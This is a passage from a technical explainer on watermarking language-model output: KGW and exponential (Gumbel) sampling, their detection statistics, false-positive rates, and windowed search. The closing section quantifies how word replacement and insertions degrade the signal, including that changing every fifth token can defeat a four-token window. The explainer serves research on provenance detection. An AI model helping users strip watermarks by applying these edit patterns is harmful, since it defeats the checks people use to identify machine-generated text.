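The false-positive rate still depends on the key. The guarantee assumes the colours are random, but an operator's key fixes them. If a key happens to make many common word pairs green, human texts in general will score too high, even if the detector skips repeats within each text. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this effect with 100 keys on 10,000 unwatermarked news texts of 200 tokens, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. With a one-token window, the worst key had an actual rate of 1.7%. With a two-token window,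 the worst rate was 1.1%, because longer sequences are rarer and each one affects fewer texts.

They ran the same test on Unigram, a related watermark that uses the same green list for every token. With its worst key, the detector flagged 17%. They argue that raising the threshold for an unlucky key would be unreliable, because the right threshold would depend on the kind of text.

### Testing several keys

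An operator can make the green lists harder to discover by switching at random between several keys. The detector then has to try each key, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. With ten keys, the threshold rises from 4 to about 4.5.

The same approach can trace a text to a particular user if each user's output carries a different pattern. Fernandez and colleagues simulated this with both KGW and EXP. With 100,000 possible users and an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, a match needs a p-value below about 1 in 100 billion. They could still identify the source of about half of the unedited watermarked texts.

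### Watermarked passages in longer documents

The z-test counts green tokens across the whole document, so unwatermarked text around a watermarked passage lowers the z-score. With γ = 0.25, a 100-token passage with 60 green tokens has a z-score of 8.1 on its own. If someone pastes it into a 900-token essay they wrote themselves, the document still has 35 more green tokens than expected, but the standard deviation is about three times as large. The z-score drops to 2.6, and the detector misses the passage.

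The follow-up paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduces a windowed test, WinMax, for such documents. It computes z for every continuous stretch of the text and keeps the highest value:

z_max = max over i < j of [(Gⱼ − Gᵢ) − γ(j − i)] / √(γ(1 − γ)(j − i))

Here Gⱼ is the number of green tokens among the first j. The search can find the pasted passage even when its start and end are unknown.

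A document of 1,000 tokens contains about half a million such stretches, and some will score highly by chance. With γ = 0.25, six green tokens in a row already give a z-score of 4.2, and an unwatermarked text of that length has about a one in six chance of containing such a run. A threshold of 4 would therefore cause far too many false alarms. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead run WinMax on unwatermarked text and choose the threshold that gives the desired false-positive rate.

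"On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models" tested WinMax by inserting watermarked text into human-written documents, in one passage or several. WinMax did clearly better than the ordinary z-test when only 10% of the document was watermarked. With larger shares the two did about equally well, so the higher threshold WinMax needs seems to cancel most of its benefit in those cases.

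At 10%, WinMax also outperformed a search through a log of the model's past outputs. The search compares the whole document with each logged text, so the match weakens as the surrounding human text gets longer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a test that looks for unusually long runs of green tokens, but it did no better than the ordinary z-test.

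## How exponential sampling marks text

EXP leaves the model's probabilities alone and uses the key to settle the draw. For every candidate token v, the pseudorandom function turns the key, the context window and v itself into a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens therefore gets 50,000 numbers at each step. The software outputs the token with the largest value of

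Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

Here pᵥ is the token's probability, after the temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens have had their effect.

Take the cup of tea example again, without "milk" and with the other probabilities rounded. Suppose the key gives the three remaining tokens the numbers 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Next token | Probability p | Keyed number R | Exponent 1/p | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
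| tea | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.36 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.33 | 0.70 |
| water | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.0003 |

The software outputs "coffee", even though "tea" was more likely. To beat "coffee", "tea" would have needed a number above 0.84 and "water" one above 0.93.

Less likely tokens have larger exponents, which push their numbers, all between 0 and 1, closer to zero. A token with a probability of 1% would have needed a number above 0.996 to win this draw. When all the candidates are equally likely, they have the same exponent, so the one with the highest number wins. Aaronson spelled out only this case in his 2022 lecture.

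A simpler rule, such as multiplying each number by the token's probability, would give the wrong odds. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Under multiplication, the less likely token wins only if its number is more than twice the other's, which happens a quarter of the time. Under the power rule, it wins if its number exceeds the square root of the other's, which happens a third of the time. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson described finding the rule as a calculus problem in which he wrote down the properties he wanted and worked backwards.

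### Why every token keeps its probability

The proof is easiest to follow as a race, which is how Sander and colleagues present the rule in *TextSeal2*. Each token runs a lane of length −ln Rᵥ at speed pᵥ, so its finishing time is

Tᵥ = −ln Rᵥ / pᵥ

The logarithm of Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ) is −Tᵥ, so the token with the largest Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ) finishes first. In the example, "coffee" finishes at 0.35, "tea" at 1.02 and "water" at 8.05.

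Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, write the proof out in full. To anyone without the key, the numbers look like independent draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that token v is still running at time t is then

P(Tᵥ > t) = P(Rᵥ < e^(−pᵥt)) = e^(−pᵥt)

This is an exponential distribution with rate pᵥ, which gives the method its name. For v to win at time t, it must finish at that moment, which has probability density pᵥe^(−pᵥt). Every other token u must still be running, and for each of them the chance is e^(−pᵤt). Multiplying all these terms adds their exponents, and the probabilities of all the tokens sum to one, so the product is pᵥe^(−t). Adding up over all possible times gives

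P(v wins) = ∫₀^∞ pᵥe^(−t) dt = pᵥ

So "tea" still wins half the time, "coffee" 30% and "water" 20%.

The winning time has the same density, e^(−t), whichever token wins. Since Rᵥ equals e^(−pᵥTᵥ), the winner's number averages 1/(1 + pᵥ). Over the keys that make "coffee" win, its number averages 0.77, compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. The detector tests for this excess. A token with probability 1 again carries no signal.

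### The same rule as added noise

Many papers describe the watermark in terms of Gumbel noise. Taking the logarithm of the finishing time and reversing its sign gives

−ln Tᵥ = ln pᵥ + Gᵥ, where Gᵥ = −ln(−ln Rᵥ)

If Rᵥ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Gᵥ follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. The token with the shortest time also has the highest sum of log-probability and noise Gᵥ, so the software can compute this sum for each token and output the one with the highest.

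| Next token | ln p | Gumbel noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | −0.69 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| coffee | −1.20 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| water | −1.61 | −0.48 | −2.09 |

*Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) starts from the logits instead. Under softmax, ln pᵥ equals lᵥ/θ minus the same constant for every token, so the software can skip the softmax and output the token with the highest lᵥ/θ + Gᵥ. This also avoids numbers too small for a computer's usual number format. For example, if a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a pseudorandom number of 0.5, the power rule requires computing 0.5 to the power of 10,000.

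The Gumbel-max trick is an old method of ordinary sampling that adds fresh Gumbel noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. EXP changes only the noise, which it computes from the key. KGW also adds to logits, but it then draws the token at random, whereas EXP makes no further random draw after adding the noise.

The noise must follow a Gumbel distribution for tokens to be chosen with their softmax probabilities. Zhao and colleagues designed a related watermark that adds exponential noise instead, which favours likely tokens more strongly than ordinary sampling does. If "tea" and "coffee" were the only candidates, with their original logits of 2.0 and 1.5, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 would choose "coffee" 38% of the time, and their method would choose it 30%. The keyed version of their method preserves these odds rather than the softmax probabilities.

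Inverse transform sampling also keeps the softmax probabilities, but without Gumbel noise. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token on which a single random number lands. It gives each token the same probability as the EXP rule does, and Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) call the two equivalent in *TextSeal*. But the two methods use the random numbers differently and will often pick different tokens, so a detector built for one would not work on the other.

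Kuditipudi and colleagues built watermarks from both exponential and inverse transform sampling and found the exponential one much stronger, with the inverse transform version needing roughly two to three times as many tokens to reach a comparable p-value. The inverse transform version has the advantage of a smaller key, because it uses one number per step plus a shuffled order of the vocabulary, while EXP uses a number for every token in the vocabulary at each step.

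EXP works on whatever probabilities it receives, so an operator can combine it with KGW. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using KGW's boost to set the probabilities and then keyed sampling to pick the token. Either detector would then work on the text, but the text would also have KGW's distortion.

### What "distortion-free" promises

Researchers often call EXP distortion-free. The proof above supports this for a single token, averaged over keys:

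average over K of P(next token is v | text so far, K) = pᵥ

Once the key is fixed, the token probabilities are very different from the model's. The key in the example gives "coffee" a probability of 1 and every other token 0.

The same holds at every later step, so a fixed key and a fixed prompt always produce the same text. *TextSeal* points out that a user who asks a chatbot to try again would get the same answer. Aaronson suggested in the AXRP interview that an operator could mix in some truly random draws, which would weaken the watermark but restore some variety.

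The claim that EXP does not reduce text quality also rests on the single-token guarantee. The technology blogger John Gruber was skeptical in 2026, writing that it was highly unlikely that anyone could put a detectable signal into word choice without affecting the meaning. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, answers that the text was always one sample from an enormous number of possible texts, nearly all of them about equally good. The key selects one of them, with no tendency to select a worse one. Aaronson is right about any single word choice, but whether the argument extends to a whole text depends on whether the same context window recurs.

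### When a context window comes back

Dathathri and colleagues define a stronger property for whole texts. A watermark has it if, averaged over keys, the probability of each complete response y is the same as without the watermark:

average over K of P(y | prompt, K) = P(y | prompt)

Basic EXP does not meet this standard. When a context window recurs, the pseudorandom function returns the same numbers, so the two draws are not independent.

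Suppose a window comes up twice in a story, and both times the model gives "tea", "coffee" and "water" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ordinary sampling would pick the same drink both times in 38% of stories (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), while EXP always does. Across many keys, "tea" still appears half the time in each place, so the single-token guarantee holds, but the story as a whole is more repetitive than it would be under ordinary sampling. If the model's probabilities have changed by the second occurrence, EXP can pick a different token, but the two choices are still correlated.

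Choosing the same token again also makes the next window repeat an earlier one, so the following step reuses old numbers too. The text can then keep repeating an earlier passage for as long as the model's probabilities stay similar, and it may end up in a loop.

Kuditipudi and colleagues produced such loops by asking Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, for lists, including 20 titles for a paper on watermarking. They computed the numbers from only the preceding token. The model put the same token, such as a line break or a comma, between items, so every item began with the same numbers, and the lists degenerated into repetition. A window of four tokens gave much better lists, though some were still noticeably repetitive. The milder repetition that Xie and colleagues measured with a two-token window fits this pattern.

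It is less clear how much this matters with longer windows. In *TextSeal*, from May 2026, Sander and colleagues wrote that windows of at least three tokens rarely repeat in practice, and they left the problem uncorrected in their main tests. In *TextSeal2*, from October, they noted that windows repeat often in code and in long reasoning traces. Both statements can be true if the amount of repetition depends on the kind of text. An operator can restore the whole-text guarantee by drawing ordinary random numbers whenever a window has already appeared in the response.

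This difference between one token and a whole text explains why researchers disagree about whether EXP distorts a model's output. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), a summary of work by Kuditipudi and colleagues, judges whole texts and groups Aaronson's watermark with KGW as schemes that systematically bias the output. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) judges single tokens and lists the same watermark as non-distortionary. Park and colleagues also warn that the single-token guarantee for their own watermark covers neither a fixed key nor the distribution of whole texts, and the same is true of EXP.

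A quality test may therefore find a difference even for a watermark proven to cause none on average. *Token-Specific Watermarking with Enhanced Detectability and Semantic Coherence for Large Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities for EXP-edit, the variant by Kuditipudi and colleagues. Sampling from the whole vocabulary gave 16.2 with the watermark and 13.2 without it. Sampling from the 50 most likely tokens gave 9.6 with it and 8.2 without. The paper treats these values as close, but the increases of 23% and 17% are about as large as those Ceppi and Sanchez found for KGW with δ = 2 on a different model. Since the proof implies no increase on average over keys, the gap may come from the particular key, from reused numbers or from chance variation between samples.

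### Two sources for the numbers

In Aaronson's version, the numbers come from the preceding tokens, and the operator chooses how many to use. In the AXRP interview, he advised basing this choice on how much editing the operator expects. If someone might change one word in every K, the run of tokens, including the candidate, should be shorter than K. Within that limit, it should be as long as possible so that the watermark is harder to notice.

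Kuditipudi and colleagues took the preceding tokens out of the calculation. Their key is a long sequence of n entries, ξ₁ to ξₙ, and each entry holds a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. To write a response, the software picks a random starting point τ in the sequence and uses one entry per token:

the i-th token uses entry ξ at position i + τ, returning to the start after position n

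The software then applies the same exponential rule. A repeated phrase no longer breaks the guarantee, because its second occurrence uses different entries in the sequence. The guarantee therefore covers a whole response of at most n tokens, averaged over keys. Token n + 1 reuses the first token's numbers. The detector isn't given the starting point, so it has to search the sequence for the stretch that best matches the text.

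The random starting point also restores some variety, since a prompt can now have up to n different answers under a fixed key instead of one. But answers to the same prompt that share a starting point are identical. With 256 possible starting points, 20 answers are enough to make it more likely than not that two of them match, an example of the birthday paradox.

Answers with different starting points can still use some of the same entries, which makes them slightly dependent on each other. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not find this noticeable in practice. They calculate that n must be much larger than m × T² for T answers of m tokens each to be practically indistinguishable from ordinary output when taken together. That threshold is 10,000 entries for ten answers of 100 tokens, and 100 trillion for a million such answers. Detection time grows in proportion to n, so a large chatbot service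 could not extend the guarantee to all its output.

If the numbers are computed from preceding tokens, a window long enough to make repeats rare also makes the watermark easier to damage by editing. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that for Alpaca-7B, whose word choices are fairly predictable, the window would need about ten tokens to make repeats negligible across the same ten answers. Changing any one of those tokens would destroy the signal in the token that follows the window.

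In practice, the researchers recommend a sequence of only 256 entries, which makes detection fast. Responses longer than 256 tokens lose the formal guarantee, but the researchers noticed no effect on quality.

### One name for different watermarks

Aaronson never published a paper on his scheme. He says that by the time he sat down to write one, the field had already absorbed the idea and moved on. Other researchers named the scheme, and they have used "EXP" for both Aaronson's version and the fixed-sequence version by Kuditipudi and colleagues.

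This can mislead readers who compare results. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) reports that EXP did slightly worse than the paper's own method when random edits changed 50-token texts, because EXP requires the text to line up exactly with a fixed key sequence. That weakness comes from using a fixed sequence with a simple detector. Aaronson's version has no such sequence, so the result is little evidence of how well it would perform. In *MarkLLM* (2024), which describes a widely available software toolkit for testing watermarks, EXP means Aaronson's version.

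| Name | What it refers to | Where |
|---|---|---|
| EXP | Numbers computed from preceding tokens (Aaronson's version) | *MarkLLM*; Park and colleagues |
| EXP | Fixed key sequence, with a detector that needs exact alignment | Kuditipudi and colleagues; *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* |
| EXP-edit | Fixed key sequence, with a detector that tolerates insertions and deletions | Kuditipudi and colleagues; *MarkLLM* |
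| EXP-hash | Aaronson's version, as rebuilt for comparison | Kuditipudi and colleagues |
| EXPGumbel | Aaronson's version, computed by adding Gumbel noise | A later addition to the toolkit's software |
| Gumbel-max | Aaronson's version | Sander and colleagues |
| Gumbel watermark | Aaronson's version | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gumbel Softmax scheme | Aaronson's version | Aaronson |

In Kuditipudi and colleagues' work, EXP and EXP-edit generate text in the same way and differ only in the detector. GumbelSoft is a separate watermark. Park and colleagues explain that it adds keyed Gumbel noise to the logits but then samples a token at random from the result instead of choosing the one with the highest total, so it does not have EXP's single-token guarantee.

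## How exponential sampling is detected

To test a text for EXP, the detector recomputes R, the keyed number for each token, and checks whether these numbers are higher than expected by chance. A reader of Aaronson's 2026 blog post asked how detection could work without the prompt, and Aaronson replied that this was, in some sense, the main technical problem his scheme solved.

Aaronson's test gives each token the score

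s = −ln(1 − R)

and adds up the scores. A token with an R of 0.5 scores 0.69, one with 0.9 (like "coffee" in the cup of tea example) scores 2.30, and one with 0.99 scores 4.61. Numbers very close to 1 therefore count for much more than numbers slightly above average.

### From the total to a p-value

In text written without the key, R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A token scores more than x when R is above 1 − e^(−x), which happens with probability e^(−x). Each score therefore follows an exponential distribution with a mean and variance of 1, and the sum of T independent scores follows a Gamma distribution with shape T. Fernandez and colleagues use this to compute the p-value of a total score S:

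p = Γ(T, S) / Γ(T) = e^(−S) × (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(T−1)/(T − 1)!)

Γ(T, S) is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard statistical software can compute.

An unwatermarked text of 100 tokens scores 100 on average, and only 1% of such texts score above 124.7. A score of 150 has a p-value of about 6 in a million. That score is five standard deviations above the mean, so the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, which is 20 times too low. The Gamma distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution, so a detector that relied on z-scores would raise too many false alarms at strict thresholds.

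The exact formula assumes independent scores, and repeated phrases break that assumption in EXP as they do in KGW. In the earlier 300-token shopping list, a dash follows a line break 50 times, so with a one-token window the dash gets the same R every time. Under about one key in twelve, that R is above 0.917. If the other tokens score about average, the list's total score then exceeds a threshold meant to allow 3 false alarms in 100,000.

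As with KGW, the remedy is to count each combination of window and token only once. This needs no model and takes almost no computing time. Sander and colleagues use it in *TextSeal*, a watermark built on EXP. On a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the detector's false-positive rate closely followed the intended rate down to 1 in 10,000.

### What watermarked text scores

In watermarked text, the mean score depends on how likely the chosen token was. If a token with probability p wins the draw, the chance that its number is at most r is r^(1/p). This is the Beta(1/p, 1) distribution, with density (1/p) r^(1/p − 1). The mean score is therefore

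∫₀¹ (1/p) r^(1/p − 1) × (−ln(1 − r)) dr = ∫₀¹ (1 − r^(1/p)) / (1 − r) dr

where the second integral comes from integrating the first by parts. If 1/p is a whole number n, the fraction equals 1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1), and its integral is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum is the nth harmonic number. The integral extends it to values of 1/p that are not whole numbers, so the mean score is always the harmonic number of 1/p.

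When the model has only one possible next token, that token scores 1 on average, the same as a token in unwatermarked text. The average rises to 1.5 for a token chosen from two equally likely options and 2.08 for one chosen from four. For a very unlikely token with probability p, the average approaches ln(1/p) + 0.577, where 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant.

The table gives the average score per token for several kinds of choice, and how long a text must be for its average total to reach a p-value of 3 in 100,000, equivalent to a z-score of 4.

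| Choice at every step | Mean score per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| One forced token | 1.00 | never enough |
| Two tokens, 99% and 1% | 1.05 | about 7,100 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1.50 | about 83 |
| "Tea", "coffee" and "water" at 50%, 30% and 20% | 1.78 | about 38 |
| Four equally likely tokens | 2.08 | about 22 |

Another score is −ln R, which is low in watermarked text. Its mean is 1 in unwatermarked text and falls to p when a token with probability p is chosen in watermarked text. With two equally likely options, the gap between these means is 0.5, the same as for Aaronson's score. With four, it is 0.75, compared with 1.08 for Aaronson's. Fernandez and colleagues found that −ln R performed worse in their experiments. Kuditipudi and colleagues used it in their proofs because the gap has a simple form, but used Aaronson's score in practice.

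### The lower bound from entropy

Fernandez and colleagues also prove a minimum for the expected total:

expected total ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1) × H_T

The factor π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645, and H_T is the sum of −pₜ ln pₜ over the text, where pₜ is the probability of the token chosen at step t. The paper calls H_T the entropy of the text, but Shannon's entropy sums such terms over every candidate token at each step, while H_T includes only the chosen one. This makes the bound very loose. With four equally likely options, the lower bound on the average score per token is 1.22, while the true average is 2.08.

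Shannon entropy gives a stronger bound. The harmonic number of 1/p is at least 1 + 0.645 × ln(1/p), and the expected value of ln(1/p) is the entropy in nats, so the expected score per token is at least 1 + 0.645 × the entropy. For four equally likely options, this raises the guarantee to 1.89. Each bit of entropy raises the bound by about 0.45. The variance is at most π²/6 per token, so the total score of a long text rarely falls far below its expected value.

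It is unclear how much entropy computer code has. Aaronson expects most code to have plenty, because a programmer can choose among many variable names and write either a + b or b + a. A reader of his blog objected that models copy the conventions of the existing code and that automatic formatters remove any freedom in spacing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the KGW signal was weakest in code, which partly supports the objection because both watermarks depend on entropy.

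Raising the temperature increases entropy and so makes EXP easier to detect. Fernandez and colleagues tested EXP on the same Guanaco-7B prompts as KGW, again at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With a four-token window, the detector detected 43% of answers at a temperature of 0.8, 71% at 1.0 and 80% at 1.1. With a one-token window, it detected 35%, 66% and 77% at the same temperatures. KGW's detection rates ranged from 41% to 88% as δ rose from 2 to 4, so neither watermark was clearly easier to detect.

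Results on a newer model are similar. Sander and colleagues used TextSeal on OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, which answered 6,000 questions in five languages at a temperature of 0.7. The answers averaged 150 tokens, and the detector caught 63.3% of them at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Aligning text with a fixed key sequence

The detector for EXP-edit, the version by Kuditipudi and colleagues, has to find the part of the fixed key sequence that the text used. It lays the text alongside the sequence at every possible starting point and computes the cost of each alignment:

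cost = Σ ln(1 − R)

This is Aaronson's total with the sign reversed, so a lower cost means a better match. The detector keeps the lowest cost it finds.

If someone adds or deletes a word, the tokens after it no longer line up with their key entries. Suppose the first four tokens used entries 41 to 44, and an editor inserts a word after the third. A rigid alignment would then compare the fourth original token with entry 45. EXP-edit can skip the inserted word instead and match that token with entry 44. At each point, it chooses the cheapest of three moves:

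- pair the next token with the next key entry, which adds ln(1 − R) to the cost
- skip a key entry, which adds a penalty g
- skip a token, which also adds g

This is a form of edit distance, a standard count of the insertions and deletions that separate two strings. Kuditipudi and colleagues set g to 0 for EXP-edit. Skipping is still penalized, because every pairing lowers the distance and a skip gives one up.

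With so many possible alignments, even unwatermarked text will match some part of the key fairly well, so the Gamma formula no longer applies. The detector instead generates N random key sequences, finds the best alignment of the text with each, and computes

p = (1 + number of random sequences that match at least as well as the real key) / (N + 1)

If the text is unwatermarked, the real key is just another random sequence, so the p-value is valid for any text length and any scoring rule. But with N random sequences, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(N + 1). Kuditipudi and colleagues used 500 random sequences in one experiment, which allows a minimum of about 0.002, and 5,000 in their others, which allows 0.0002. An operator who wanted a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would need at least 99,999.

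The search is also slow. For a text of m tokens, a key of n entries and a block of k tokens to align, the time to find the best match with one key grows as

m × n × k²

Doubling the key length doubles the detection time, and so does doubling the text length if the block size stays the same. Kuditipudi and colleagues aligned the whole text as one block in their experiments. With only one block to place, the time grows as n × m², where n is the key length and m is the text length, so a text twice as long takes four times as long to test. Testing a 200-token answer with a 256-entry key takes about 10 million steps, or 5 billion with 500 random keys. Aaronson's test needs 200 keyed numbers for the same answer.

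The search is easy to split among many processors. Kuditipudi and colleagues also avoided most of the computation by computing the best match just once for each of thousands of human-written passages of the same length, then comparing every watermarked text with those results. But the p-value then tests only whether the text resembles passages from that dataset, whereas the original method makes no assumption about who wrote the text or how.

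A longer key also gives unwatermarked text more chances to match by luck. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value of watermarked text is at most about

2n × e^(−mα²/8)

where α is the average of 1 − p over the chosen tokens. The bound grows only in proportion to key length but shrinks exponentially with text length. (The proof covers a simpler detector without gaps that uses −ln R.) In their measurements, a key of 4,096 entries required only four to eight more tokens than a key of 64 entries for roughly the same detection power. Computing time is therefore a tighter limit on key length than the loss of signal.

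The results again depend on how unpredictable the model's word choices are. The average α was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, but only 0.28 for the instruction-following model Alpaca-7B. On the first two models, EXP-edit did slightly better than KGW with δ = 2. On Alpaca, where the median answer was about 100 tokens long, only about a quarter of the answers reached a p-value of 0.01 or less, and KGW did noticeably better. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute KGW's advantage there largely to its boost, which makes the model's word choices less predictable and so allows a stronger signal.

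### A score that gives rare words more credit

Aaronson's version needs no search, and its detector can be changed without changing how the model writes. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, replaces the logarithm with a power law:

s = min(1/√ε, 1/√(1 − R)) − (2 − √ε)

Here ε is ln(1/FPR)/T, where FPR is the permitted false-positive rate. The first term rises steeply as R approaches 1, up to a cap of 1/√ε. Subtracting 2 − √ε makes the average zero for unwatermarked text.

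The table compares the two scores for a 400-token text at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both scores are measured in standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text.

| R | Aaronson's score | Lattimore's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 3.61 | 5.41 |

Lattimore's new score is meant for text where the model is nearly certain of every token. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the likely token is chosen with almost any number, so it provides very little evidence. The unlikely token is chosen about once in a hundred steps, but its number then averages 0.99. Most of the evidence comes from these rare choices, and the new score gives them more weight.

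In theory, the number of tokens needed with Aaronson's score grows as 1/H², where H is the average entropy per token. For a model that faces the same lopsided choice at every step, Lattimore's score reduces this to roughly 1/H, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the entropy then roughly doubles the text needed instead of quadrupling it. Lattimore also shows that no score with an exponential or thinner tail can achieve this 1/H growth. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about tails in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, but used it to design a new watermark rather than a new test for EXP.

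Lattimore proves that no detector without access to the model could do much better, assuming the probabilities at each step are independent draws from a distribution that treats all tokens alike. Even when the detector knows the model, any watermark that preserves each token's probability needs at least ln(1/(4e))/H tokens to keep both kinds of error at or below a rate e, with H in natural units. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and errors of at most 1%, the minimum is 58 tokens.

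Lattimore publishes no full experiments on the new test, but reports that in brief trials its score did better than Aaronson's on artificial low-entropy examples and slightly worse on real language. It probably did worse on real language because the theory ignores constant and logarithmic factors, which matter in texts of ordinary length. The test needs no model, but its threshold has no simple formula, so an operator would have to find it by simulation for each text length and false-positive rate. Lattimore suggests running both tests and correcting for the extra chance of a false alarm.

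### Using a model to weight the tokens

Real text usually mixes many nearly forced tokens with a few open choices. Tsur and colleagues found that when Llama and Mistral models did routine tasks, the most likely token had a probability of at least 50% in more than 90% of steps. These nearly forced tokens add noise to the total score but almost no signal.

Suppose a text has 80 forced tokens and 20 that the model chose from four equally likely options. Those 20 tokens raise the expected total score by 21.7, and the standard deviation over all 100 tokens is 10, so the z-score is about 2.2. If the detector could ignore the forced tokens, the standard deviation would fall to 4.5 and the same excess would give a z-score of about 4.8.

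If the detector knew every token's original probability, the best possible test would follow from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. It adds up

(1/p − 1) × ln R

which gives forced tokens a weight of zero and unlikely ones a large weight. Fernandez and colleagues obtained extremely low p-values with this test. But it requires running the original model, and the probabilities are sensitive to the whole context, so any editing removed its advantage. The p-value also has no exact formula, only an upper bound.

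TextSeal uses a less demanding method. A second model reads the text and estimates the entropy Hᵢ at each token. Sander and colleagues then multiply the token's score by the weight

wᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9 × (Hᵢ − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in the text. The most open choice gets a weight of 1 and the most predictable gets 0.1. In the example above, these weights would give a z-score of 4.75, nearly as high as ignoring the forced tokens altogether.

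The weights depend on the text and not on the key, so a poor estimate of entropy weakens the signal but does not bias the test towards finding a watermark in human writing. The weighted total no longer follows Aaronson's exact Gamma distribution, so Sander and colleagues approximate it with another Gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. On the million Wikipedia passages, the actual false-positive rate never exceeded the intended rate.

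They measured the benefit on answers of up to 400 tokens by Qwen3.5-27B at a temperature of 0.8.

| Model that estimates entropy | Median p-value | Time per token | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 63,000 | 0.007 ms | none |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, compressed to 4 bits | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| Qwen3.5-27B, the model that wrote the text | 1 in 160 million | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

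The small model lowers the median p-value by a factor of about 25 and fits on an ordinary graphics card. The original model lowers it by another factor of 100. This change has the best evidence of any change to Aaronson's test, because the gain appears on real text from a recent model.

These figures include a small loss in detection strength from using two keys. TextSeal switches between the keys at random, using the second for about 10% of tokens, so that the same prompt doesn't always get the same answer. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it computes both scores and adds 90% of the first to 10% of the second. Sander and colleagues calculate that this lowers the z-score by about a tenth, so the detector needs roughly a fifth more text than with one key. If the model used both keys equally, the detector would need twice as much text as with one key.

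### Finding a passage in a longer document

Unwatermarked text around a watermarked passage weakens Aaronson's test just as it weakens KGW's. Sander and colleagues placed 400-token watermarked answers in Wikipedia text. Once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens, the test on the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01.

They therefore also test parts of the document separately. WinMax, the windowed test for KGW, tries every stretch of text, but TextSeal tries only windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, each overlapping the next by half. A 12,000-token document then has about 1,000 windows instead of 72 million stretches, so the correction for multiple tests is much smaller. With this search, the detector reached a p-value below 1 in 10,000 when the answer made up 3.3% of a document of that length.

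The search can also combine several separate windows, but each additional window requires a larger correction. In 8,000-token documents, the search found the watermark when Sander and colleagues split the answer into two or three pieces. It failed with five pieces of 80 tokens each, because the signal in each piece was too weak to make up for the correction.

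## What changing some of the words does to each watermark

Adding human text around a watermarked passage leaves the passage intact. Changing words inside it damages the watermark more, because in both KGW and Aaronson's version of EXP, the keyed numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it.

When an editor replaces one token, the new token scores like ordinary text because it was chosen without the key. The replaced token was also in the context window for each of the next h tokens, so the pseudorandom function now returns numbers for them that are unrelated to the ones the model used. Those h tokens then score like ordinary text too, even though they are unchanged.

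A token therefore keeps its signal only if it and the h tokens before it all survive. If an editor replaces a share e of the tokens at random, the share that still carries signal is about

(1 − e)^(h+1)

| Tokens replaced | No window | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |

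The z-score falls in the same proportion. Because z grows with the square root of the text's length, a longer text can make up for the loss, but the length needed rises quickly. After 30% of the tokens have changed, the detector needs about 4 times as much text with a one-token window and 35 times as much with a four-token window.

Inserting or deleting a token destroys the watermark signal in the next h tokens. Insertion also adds a token that carries no signal, and deletion also removes the deleted token's own signal.

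The formula assumes that edits fall at random, and their placement matters a great deal. Suppose 40 tokens are replaced in a 200-token text with a four-token window. If the 40 form one block, only the block and the four tokens after it lose their signal, so 78% of the text still carries the watermark. If they are scattered at random, 33% does. If the editor replaces exactly every fifth token, nothing is left, which is why Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that changing 20% of the tokens is enough to evade detection with a window of four. Rewriting a few sentences therefore does much less damage than changing the same number of words throughout the text.

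### A worked comparison

In this example, the text has 200 tokens, and the model has four equally likely options for each one. KGW uses γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. We assume that each option is green with probability one half, independently of the others, and that the editor picks replacements at random without knowing the key.

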